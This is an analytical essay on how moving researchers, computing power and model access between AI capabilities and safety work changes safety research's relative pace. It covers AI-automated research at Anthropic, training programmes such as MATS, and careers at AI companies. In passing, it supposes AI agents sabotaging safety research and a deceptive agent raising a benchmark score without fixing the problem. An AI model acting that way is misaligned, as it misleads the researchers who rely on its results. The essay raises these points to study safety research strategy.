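People who want safety to gain on capabilities would favour harmless but useless work if they judged each project by its contribution to safety divided by its contribution to capabilities. Suppose one project adds as much to safety as a tenth of an average researcher and nothing to capabilities, while another adds as much to safety as ten researchers and as much to capabilities as five. The first has an infinite ratio and the second a ratio of 2, but in the base case the second raises the relative pace nearly 100 times as much. This is a reason not to judge single projects by the ratio, but it isn't an objection to the goal of raising relative pace.

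The ratio also leaves out what would have happened without the project. Many more people work on capabilities than on safety, so someone else is more likely to find a capabilities result soon than a safety result. If another group would have found the capabilities result three months later, the project brought that result forward by only three months.

Christiano feared that a safety community which avoided everything useful would do no engineering and so never learn to put its ideas into practice. Conjecture's staff, by contrast, argued that money and prestige reward capabilities work so strongly that people will always find plausible reasons to call it safety. They wanted an overwhelming case for any such project. The commenter from DeepMind had felt more social pressure to work on safety than on capabilities, so this temptation is probably stronger in some workplaces than in others.

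Someone who cares only about when the danger arrives would still choose the harmless project, even if the danger is five years away and the more useful project would make it arrive only about five hours sooner.

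## Does it still matter where people work when AI does much of the research?

The calculations so far count only people as researchers, but this is no longer accurate for AI companies. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a brief instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Claude at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work but did none of the work entirely without people.

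For this estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of that work AI does. Models from the same family may overrate each other's work. Even if AI does a quarter of the work, it may not account for a quarter of the progress.

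METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the same question. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

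### Does AI replace researchers or complement them?

To include AI in the research production function, economists replace the number of researchers with total research effort. If AI can do everything that a researcher does, this is

research effort = L + X

where L is the number of people and X is AI's work, measured in average researchers. Suppose AI does the work of ten people for every person in either field. The safety field in the base case then has the effort of 11,000 people, and 100 movers raise it by 0.9 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

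But AI may do some tasks very well and others not at all, while research needs both. An AI system might run a hundred experiments overnight, yet someone still has to decide which results to believe. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a formula for this case:

research effort = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here α (alpha) is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The paper sets σ at 0.61, so more work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another. If AI lacks the capacity to do all the tasks it is able to do, people help with some of them and the formula reduces to L + X.

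The next table applies both formulas to the base case, with AI doing the work of ten people per researcher. As before, the pace is proportional to the square root of effort.

| Share of tasks AI can do in both fields | Pace of both fields, compared with no AI | Safety pace after 100 people move | Capabilities pace | Relative pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | the same | +4.9% | −0.25% | +5.1% |
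| Half | 2.1 times | +3.9% | −0.20% | +4.1% |
| 90 per cent | 3.3 times | +0.5% | −0.03% | +0.5% |
| All | 3.3 times | +0.5% | −0.02% | +0.5% |

When AI can do half of the tasks, each mover adds more research than before, because people are the scarce input and much of AI's work can't proceed until they make decisions. The 3.9 per cent is measured against a much faster pace, so it equals 8 per cent of the old pace, compared with 4.9 per cent without AI. Once AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, a mover matters about as little as if AI could do them all.

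More AI labour delays this change. If AI did the work of 100 people per researcher, people would remain the scarce input until AI could do about 99 per cent of the tasks. Claude does none of Anthropic's research entirely alone, so people probably still complement AI in most of the work, but the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent took only six months.

AI may also be able to do a larger share of the tasks in one field than in the other. If it can do 90 per cent of capabilities tasks but only half of safety tasks, capabilities research becomes 3.3 times as fast and safety research 2.1 times, so the pace of safety research relative to capabilities research falls by 38 per cent. About 2,500 people would have to move to safety to reverse this. More AI labour alone could not reverse it, because the tasks that only people can do would limit safety research to 2.4 times its old pace even if AI labour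 were unlimited. But if researchers found ways for AI to do 60 per cent of safety tasks instead of half, safety research would speed up by 17 per cent, more than four times the gain from moving 100 people to safety.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if this feedback would keep speeding up progress even without more people or computing power.

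The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points. If the long-run return to research, r, is 1, 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each gain of 0.065 points raises research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point.

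Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since said that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4 per cent.

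However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent, but growth over those four would be above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, and falls to about 8 per cent with an r of 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a less confident conclusion, finding self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of its simulations. In its model, this acceleration requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough and its output per unit of computing power to grow fast enough. If only the output grows, the tasks humans still do hold research back, and if AI only takes over new tasks, the same chips have to do more kinds of work. The paper estimates that the first condition is probably met but that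 the second may or may not be.

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the feedback is getting stronger. Anthropic's pace since October 2025 is about double its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, so AI's part in the speed-up seems to have grown during 2026. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The September estimate of 9 per cent may therefore already be out of date. In August 2025, before this speed-up began, METR reported that a small group of experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 at only 20 per cent, and a group of people with good forecasting records put it at 8 per cent.

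A self-sustaining acceleration would not erase the effect of earlier moves. Suppose capabilities research is two days behind because 100 people left, and AI then takes over the research. If progress from then on depends only on the results already in hand, each later result will come two days later than it would have otherwise, however fast the research becomes. But the movers would have less time to contribute to safety before the danger arrives. In the base case, 100 movers add 89 days of safety work at the old pace if the danger arrives in five years, and 36 if it arrives in two.

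### Which field does AI speed up more?

One forecaster tried to predict which areas of AI research would be the first to become ten times faster with AI's help, scoring five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. The two factors with the most weight are how clearly researchers can tell success from failure and how far progress depends on labour rather than computing power. Next is whether the work is mostly engineering or depends on new insights, followed by the length of the tasks. The other three have little weight: companies' financial incentive to automate the area, the risk that AI systems would sabotage the work, and the amount of published material available to train those systems.

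| Area | Clear feedback | Depends on labour | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Scalable oversight (helping people judge work too hard for them to judge alone) | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| **Capabilities** | | | |
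| Pretraining algorithms | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Post-training methods | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Training data | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Efficiency of training and use | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Agent software (tools and procedures built around a model) | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

On average, capabilities areas score 6.4 and safety areas 5.2. Safety has worse feedback but depends less on computing power, and these two main factors nearly cancel out. Most of the remaining difference comes from engineering, sabotage and financial incentives. Capabilities would stay ahead unless the weight given to dependence on labour more than doubled.

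The scores are rough. They combine judgements the forecaster made after about a week's work with ratings by AI models. The safety and capabilities scores also overlap a good deal, which the averages don't show. Three safety areas score higher than pretraining algorithms, where large experiments are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI to help less with designing new architectures than with making models cheaper to run, which engineers can check at low cost.

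AI can do very well on a safety problem when the feedback is clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a measured performance gap on a safety research problem, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week.

This result is evidence against the idea that AI can speed up only capabilities research. But people had already turned the safety problem into a score that the agents could improve. An improvement in one experiment may not carry over to much more capable models, and a deceptive agent might improve the score without fixing the problem.

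Claude has also become better at choosing the next step within a project. According to The Next Web, its choice at difficult points in real research sessions was better than the human researcher's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent the previous November. But somebody had already chosen the project's goal. Cunningham and colleagues give a lack of research taste as an example of what could keep AI dependent on people. Safety research may need people to choose its goals for longer than capabilities research does, because it has fewer clear measures from which an AI system could learn which goals are worth pursuing.

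### Checking takes over as the slow step

When AI speeds up one stage of research, the other stages limit how much total output can rise. Suppose writing code takes up 40 per cent of the time needed to produce a result, and everything else takes as long as before. If AI makes coding three times as fast, researchers produce only 36 per cent more results. Even if coding were instant, they would produce only 67 per cent more.

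AI may also help researchers produce more ideas than they can test. They can still benefit from the surplus by testing the most promising ideas first, but someone who produces more ideas would add less than someone who can test them or tell which to discard.

At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. People can check only a tiny part of what AI agents do there. IT之家 reports that automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

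Safety researchers can automate less of their checking than capabilities researchers can, because success in safety is harder to measure and they can't safely rely on a model they don't yet trust. A researcher who moves into safety and is good at checking may therefore help the field far more than one who writes code quickly. Such people are probably rare because learning to judge safety research takes years, which is also why the field has too few supervisors.

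### Moving computing power and model access

A company can reassign its chips much faster than people can change careers. In July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the 6 per cent doesn't measure its whole safety effort.

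Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

where labour includes both people and AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, he argues, the company had a strong reason to buy more computing power to test their additional ideas. He concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration, not the 80 per cent that METR guessed, and that this favours regulations that restrict research computing power.

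If the same formula applies to both fields, moving computing power from capabilities to safety has a large effect. If every company divided its research computing power as Anthropic did and then doubled safety's share from 6 to 12 per cent, safety research would speed up by 37 per cent, capabilities research would slow by 3 per cent, and the relative pace would rise by 41 per cent. By comparison, moving 100 people raises the relative pace by 5.1 per cent in the base case. If safety depends less on computing power, with an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.45, doubling its share still raises the relative pace by 18 per cent. Companies could match the effect of moving 100 people by reassigning between 0.7 and 1.5 per cent of their research computing power.

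Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much larger change, aimed at slowing capabilities. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing power, and just over half goes to serving customers. Tadepalli's formula implies that this would slow capabilities research by 42 per cent if labour stayed the same. Achieving the same slowdown by moving people would require about 12,500 of the 20,000 researchers to leave without being replaced, even if AI did none of the work. But serving more customers would also bring in money, which the company could later spend on more chips for research.

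Outsiders would have to verify such a change. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every computing job with its purpose, the model it used and the chip time it took, and to publish the totals. They concede that a company determined to cheat could get around this basic method, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be enough to confirm a cut from 66 to 20 per cent, but perhaps not to detect a small shift towards safety. Companies would also have an incentive to relabel capabilities work as safety work, which is easy when the same experiment serves both.

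A company could also favour safety by letting its safety researchers use each new model a month before its capabilities researchers do. If a new model arrives every three months and makes research 20 per cent faster, safety's relative pace would be 20 per cent higher for a third of the time, or nearly 7 per cent higher on average. Researchers who leave a company for an organisation that is always one such model behind would work at about 83 per cent of the pace of equally good colleagues who stay.

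More chips and better models help safety only if people can choose useful projects for them and check the results. The few people who control a company's computing power would probably do more now by moving some of it to safety than by moving a hundred researchers. Most researchers don't have that choice, but they can still help by moving to safety themselves, particularly if they do work that AI cannot yet do.

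## What follows for training programmes, hiring and career choices?

In the base case, an average researcher who joins safety research speeds it up by 0.05 per cent. If an average researcher leaves capabilities research and nobody replaces them, capabilities research slows by 0.0025 per cent, a twentieth as much. Funders, employers and researchers can use these two numbers to compare most of the choices they face, at least while people still do much of the work.

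### Six moves compared

The next table assumes that recruits do average work, that companies don't replace people who leave, and that safety work doesn't help capabilities. The newcomer and the programme graduate would otherwise have worked outside AI. The person who takes a capabilities job to learn stays for three years, then does safety research for seven at 1.2 times the average output. This person's figures are averages over the ten years. The research manager makes each member of a ten-person team 15 per cent more productive.

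| Move | Safety pace | Capabilities pace | Relative pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety team hires a research manager | +0.075% | none | +0.075% |
| A capabilities researcher switches to safety | +0.05% | −0.0025% | +0.0525% |
| A newcomer trains for safety | +0.05% | none | +0.05% |
| A safety-minded person takes a capabilities job to learn | +0.042% | +0.0008% | +0.041% |
| A capabilities researcher leaves AI | none | −0.0025% | +0.0025% |
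| A programme graduate ends up in capabilities | none | +0.0025% | −0.0025% |

A recruit from capabilities is worth only 5 per cent more than an equally good recruit from outside AI, and the difference is smaller if the old employer finds a replacement. The recruit's quality matters far more, because the gain to safety is proportional to the transfer quality, q. Recruiters should therefore look for people who would do the best safety research and pay little attention to where those people work now.

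The manager ranks first only because of the assumed 15 per cent. At 10 per cent, the manager would be worth one average researcher, and at 5 per cent, half of one.

Other assumptions can change the order too. If a capabilities researcher does the work of 20 average colleagues and the field can't replace them, their leaving slows capabilities by 0.05 per cent. Persuading them to leave AI then does as much for relative pace as adding an average safety researcher, and persuading them to do average work in safety does twice as much. People who believe that about 1,000 researchers drive nearly all progress in AI are in effect assuming this about each of them.

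The gain from adding people to safety could also be smaller than in the table. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, puts the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. In a field of 4,000, one more average researcher adds 0.0125 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent. If jobs are also so scarce that four out of five recruits take a place from someone equally good, the average gain per recruit falls to 0.0025 per cent, no more than the gain when a capabilities researcher leaves AI. A manager who made room for four additional people would then add as much as 20 recruits.

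Someone who cares only about when dangerous capabilities arrive would rank the moves differently. By that measure, moving from capabilities to safety is worth no more than leaving AI, since either move delays a danger five years away by about an hour. A newcomer to AI who goes into safety doesn't delay the danger at all, and brings it closer if their work helps capabilities.

When someone takes a capabilities job to learn, the capabilities work itself does little harm, and the main loss is the time they could have spent on safety. Suppose they could start in safety today with average output. If the danger is ten years away, they would need to return to safety with a q of 1.45 to make up for the lost years. They would need only 1.19 if the danger is 20 years away, but 2.6 if it is five years away. If there is only an even chance that they return at all, the ten-year figure rises to nearly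 3, which few people could expect to reach.

The capabilities job is a much better choice for people who can't yet do good safety research. Someone who would otherwise spend the ten years in safety with a q of 0.6 needs a q of only 0.88 when they come back. Kidd thinks the best option for many rejected applicants is to start a doctorate in computer science or build their skills at an ordinary technology company. They give up no safety research by doing so, because nobody has offered them a safety job.

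### What training programmes publish

MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for several months. In its fundraising around 2024, it estimated that each participant cost about $35,000, excluding staff time, and that adding one more would cost $22,400 to $24,400. Research expenses can add substantially to this. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended $2.3 million for one cohort's research expenses, or $23,000 per person if the cohort had 100 people.

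In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46 per cent, replied. Of these, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29 per cent did alignment research independently. One respondent, or 1.4 per cent, worked on capabilities. But 30 per cent said that they would have taken part without any stipend, so they might well have gone into safety research without MATS.

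BlueDot Impact runs much cheaper online courses. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers 342 people whom it accepted at a cost of about £440 each. By its count, 18 of them worked on AI safety when they were accepted and 123 did about two years later. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot thinks that most of the other 20 would not be there without the course. The total cost comes to about £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20. ChatGPT also caused a surge of interest in AI safety during those two years, so even some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway.

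AI Safety Camp, which brings beginners together for short research projects, commissioned an outside assessment. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, traced 101 participants and found 21 whose first publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp. Eight of these had no earlier research experience in related fields, so the camp had plausibly changed their careers. From this, Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each.

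This estimate is more careful than most, though Yagudin had attended the camp himself and a single publication is a low bar for counting someone as a researcher. Holton and Yagudin also ran a survey, in which four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the rate is 1.6 per cent, and the cost per researcher rises to between $38,000 and $188,000.

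### What a comparison group would show

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters could find no definition of an impactful role.

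Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. Selectors can't reliably rank people of similar promise, so the two groups should be almost equally able. The programmes already have the application scores, and most people's later jobs are public.

An invented example illustrates such a comparison. Suppose a programme costs $35,000 per person, and 70 per cent of the applicants it narrowly accepted work in safety 18 months later. The programme might report a cost of $50,000 per safety researcher. But if 50 per cent of those it narrowly rejected also work in safety, the programme made the difference for only 20 per cent, at a cost of $175,000 each. If half of the resulting jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, the cost per researcher added to the field is $350,000. Evaluators can't get that last figure by following up applicants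 and would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

A programme with a high figure could still be a good use of money. Holton and Yagudin estimate that supporting a safety researcher through grants costs about $80,000 a year, or $800,000 over ten years. Spending $350,000 on training instead of $50,000 raises the total by about a third. Funders with more money than good projects might accept that, but those who already turn down good researchers would do better to support them instead.

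The comparison would be least informative about the best participants. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, commented on the audit that the top three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and nobody who just missed a place resembles those three. Thomas-Walters thinks such people are also the most likely to get into safety without help. If both are right, even a small chance that a programme changed an outstanding person's career might matter more than its effect on everyone else. Rejected applicants may also join a different programme, so the comparison could make each programme look less useful than the programmes are together.

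Kidd objected in the comments to a stronger test, in which MATS would choose at random among good applicants. He argued that the mentors are volunteers who pick their own participants, and that a worse match would waste their time. He also said that the main aim of MATS is to get people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. Getting someone in sooner is a benefit, but a smaller one than bringing in someone who would never have come. Ten people who each start a year early add as much work as one person who would never have come and who stays for ten years. In the MATS survey, 10 per cent of alumni said the programme had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months.

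MATS accepts part of the criticism. Its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes MATS's understanding of its impact as "more qualitative than it should be" and asks for someone who can estimate the value of one more participant.

### Graduates who go into capabilities

The share of graduates who go into capabilities is less of a worry than it may seem. In 2023, MATS guessed that one additional typical participant working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. The base case uses a ratio of 20. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), someone from MATS put the ratio closer to 100 and reported that, according to career data, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities.

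That is one in nine, a much larger share than the 1.4 per cent in the survey. The career data may cover more recent groups, or alumni in capabilities may have been less willing to answer a survey about alignment. Even so, in the base case, the one person working on capabilities cancels only 0.6 per cent of what the other eight add. If that person does the work of ten average capabilities researchers, the loss is 6 per cent.

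Placement ratios don't measure what the programme caused, however. MATS argued in 2023 that it was not adding people to capabilities, because most of its participants were graduate students in technical subjects who would have worked in AI anyway. It also paid less than industry internships and asked applicants difficult questions about safety, partly to put off people who only wanted a career in AI. But people who accept lower pay and already know about safety are also the most likely to have gone into safety without MATS. A programme that is better at keeping out future capabilities researchers can therefore take less credit for the safety researchers it produces.

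### How many people to recruit, and from where

The most ambitious proposal is to recruit capabilities researchers on a massive scale. Its supporters would talk one-to-one with as many as possible, make safety work more prestigious, and have each generation of recruits train the next. Opponents reply that the conversations would take too long and that several prominent researchers remained unconvinced after many hours of debate.

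Persuading capabilities researchers to move to safety could be worth the time it takes. Spending ten hours with each of 20,000 researchers would take about 100 years of one person's full-time work. If one in a thousand switched, the 20 recruits would make up for that time in five years, provided that both they and the people who persuaded them were average researchers. If one in a hundred switched, safety would gain 200 people and speed up by 9.5 per cent. But the people best able to persuade an experienced researcher probably also supervise newcomers, and 200 recruits would need 50 supervisors at four newcomers each.

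A campaign could also backfire, because researchers may resent an organised attempt to change their minds, and emphasising how powerful future AI could be may encourage reckless people to build it. Opponents of mass recruitment would rather approach whichever group would produce the most good research. The base case supports this approach, except for the few researchers whose departure would noticeably slow capabilities work.

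The number of beginners is already large compared with the number of jobs. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes in AI safety in 2026. At the 21 per cent annual growth rate McAleese fitted, a field of 1,000 people adds 210 jobs in a year and a field of 4,000 adds 840. Some graduates return to university or already have jobs, but many others must be competing for the same places, so one more graduate mostly changes who gets hired. If an employer hires someone 10 per cent better than it otherwise would have, safety research gains about a tenth of an average researcher's work.

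The employers MATS Research interviewed increasingly want people who can manage projects and help others do research, as well as supervisors. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that many of the people large safety organisations have recently hired would do more good by founding or helping to build organisations that bring others into the field. Someone who spends a year persuading an equally talented friend to make a career in the field has used the year well, as long as the friend would not have joined anyway and finds a useful job.

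The essay supports this with a 2023 survey in which 60 per cent of respondents listed a programme funded by Coefficient Giving as one of the four main influences on their careers. Respondents named university groups most often, at 25 per cent. They were people who already worked on such risks or seemed likely to, so the survey has the same weakness as the programmes' own figures. It can't show how many would have taken up the work without those influences, or how many others attended a university group and then did something else. Coefficient Giving also has an interest in the success of the programmes it funds.

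Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the essay's author he didn't know how many people at safety organisations could do such work well, but that those who could should strongly consider it. That seems a better rule than a general call for more recruiters, because an organisation that recruits people without creating jobs for them increases competition for places.

There may also be a shortage of grantmakers. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, enough to employ 100 people for a year at $300,000 each. Even if colleagues would have made 90% of those grants anyway, the hire would add a year of work by ten people. However, the source is a recruitment post, and the calculation assumes that there are 100 good people to fund, which the employers in the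 MATS Research interviews doubt.

Short timelines weaken the case for training beginners. One commenter on the essay guessed that half the people who start on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. The author replied that many people, including some students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter thought that the field's impact comes mostly from helping people understand the situation rather than from research. If so, an elasticity for research output leaves out much of what recruits contribute.

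### Working at an AI company

A safety researcher at a leading AI company can study models that outsiders can't see and put safeguards into products that many people use. Some of these jobs are open mainly to engineers who already work for the company, so a capabilities job there can lead to one.

An employee's influence over company decisions could matter more than their research. If all companies gave safety about 1 per cent more of their research computing power, the effect could match that of moving 100 people. At a company that does a fifth of the field's research, the same change would be worth about 20 people. An employee with a 5 per cent chance of causing that change would therefore contribute, in expectation, as much as one average safety researcher, on top of their own work. A head of research might have such a chance, but most new employees would have a far smaller one.

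The case against joining is that the company also influences its employees, whose colleagues, pay and shares give them reasons to believe that the next model is safe enough. Their safety work may also help the company to release it sooner. If work on safeguards has a k of 15, as it might when training can't resume without them, three quarters of its benefit to relative pace disappears. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the essay, judges programmes by where they send people. He expects programmes to do harm if they mostly steer people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and good if they put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

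Some people refuse to do capabilities work. If the field would otherwise have been one average person larger, a refusal raises the pace of safety research relative to capabilities research by 0.0025 per cent. If so many people refused that the field was 5 per cent smaller, capabilities research would slow by 2.5 per cent, which would raise the relative pace as much as adding about 50 safety researchers. If companies made up nine tenths of that loss by hiring others, the effect would equal adding about five. Many people who refuse don't base their decision on these calculations, because they think it is wrong to help build something dangerous even if someone else would take the job.

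The people most worried about AI's risks are the most likely to turn down capabilities jobs. A company may therefore have fewer employees who would object to a careless release, while its research continues at nearly the same pace.

Some critics argue more broadly that safety and capabilities researchers are too close. They share employers, funders and friends, whereas environmental campaigners rarely take jobs at oil companies. On this view, the safety community gives AI companies talented staff and a reputation for responsibility, which help the companies grow. The critics want safety researchers to treat capabilities work as shameful and to press for laws that slow it down.

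Defenders of the close ties reply that shame works best on companies that care what safety researchers think, and that if those companies slowed down, less careful ones would take the lead. Safety researchers might also lose access to models, jobs on safety teams and the goodwill of the machine-learning researchers they hope to recruit.

The argument that a careful company would lose its lead is weak if the pressure only affects hiring. Suppose the company is three months ahead and permanently loses a tenth of its researchers. With an elasticity of 0.2, its research slows by about 2 per cent, so it falls back by less than eight days a year and would take about 12 years to lose its lead. The loss of influence is more serious, because a company can change its rules for releasing models in a week, and safety-minded employees may be the only people there who would object. But that concern depends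 on those employees having influence, and it does not apply to laws that slow every company alike.

### Companies founded by safety-minded researchers

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all became leading developers of a technology that their founders had considered dangerous, which is awkward for every side of this debate. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2021 some of its staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted a company more focused on safety.

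A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argued that if these companies count as results of the effort to build a safety community, that effort has probably done much more harm than good so far. The essay's author and Habryka both replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The same community supplied most of the people who had thought about AI risk before governments and the public took an interest, and the author expects that without it, the world would have met the same dangers a little later and less prepared. Habryka still found it quite plausible that the overall effect had been negative.

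Suppose safety would have only half as many people today if nobody had tried to build the field. In the base case, those efforts have made safety research 41 per cent faster, and the three companies would have to have sped up capabilities research by more than 41 per cent to outweigh that gain in relative pace. For someone who mainly wants more time, any acceleration of capabilities research is a harm.

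Founding one company can still outweigh many ordinary careers. If a new company speeds up capabilities research by 5 per cent, it offsets the effect of about 100 average safety researchers on relative pace, and a danger five years away arrives 87 days sooner. The company may also employ safety researchers. OpenAI has about 200 people working on safety, by Zico Kolter's count. If half of them would not otherwise have worked on safety, they make up for a 5 per cent speed-up in relative pace, but the danger still arrives 87 days sooner.

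The average graduate may therefore be a poor guide to a training programme's total effect. One graduate who founds a leading AI company could undo the work of a whole cohort, while another might start a safety organisation that creates dozens of jobs. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS.

People who favour working inside AI companies have to explain why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. The founders had senior jobs there, with as much influence as most employees can hope for, and still preferred to start a new company. Each new company was supposed to be more careful than the last, but it also added a competitor for the others to keep up with.

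People who would refuse all capabilities work can't show that refusal would have prevented much. Google's researchers designed the transformer without help from OpenAI or Anthropic, and other companies would presumably have built large language models eventually. If researchers concerned about safety had refused this work, the leading companies might have had fewer people willing to hold back a model that failed its safety tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

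The essay's author expects future accelerations of this kind to be much smaller, because people with no interest in safety now invest enormous sums in AI. A rough calculation supports this. A new company that brought 500 researchers into the field from outside would speed up capabilities by about 1.2 per cent, enough to offset the work of 25 safety researchers. A company that hired all 500 from existing AI companies would speed up the field only if it used them better or pushed its competitors to spend more.
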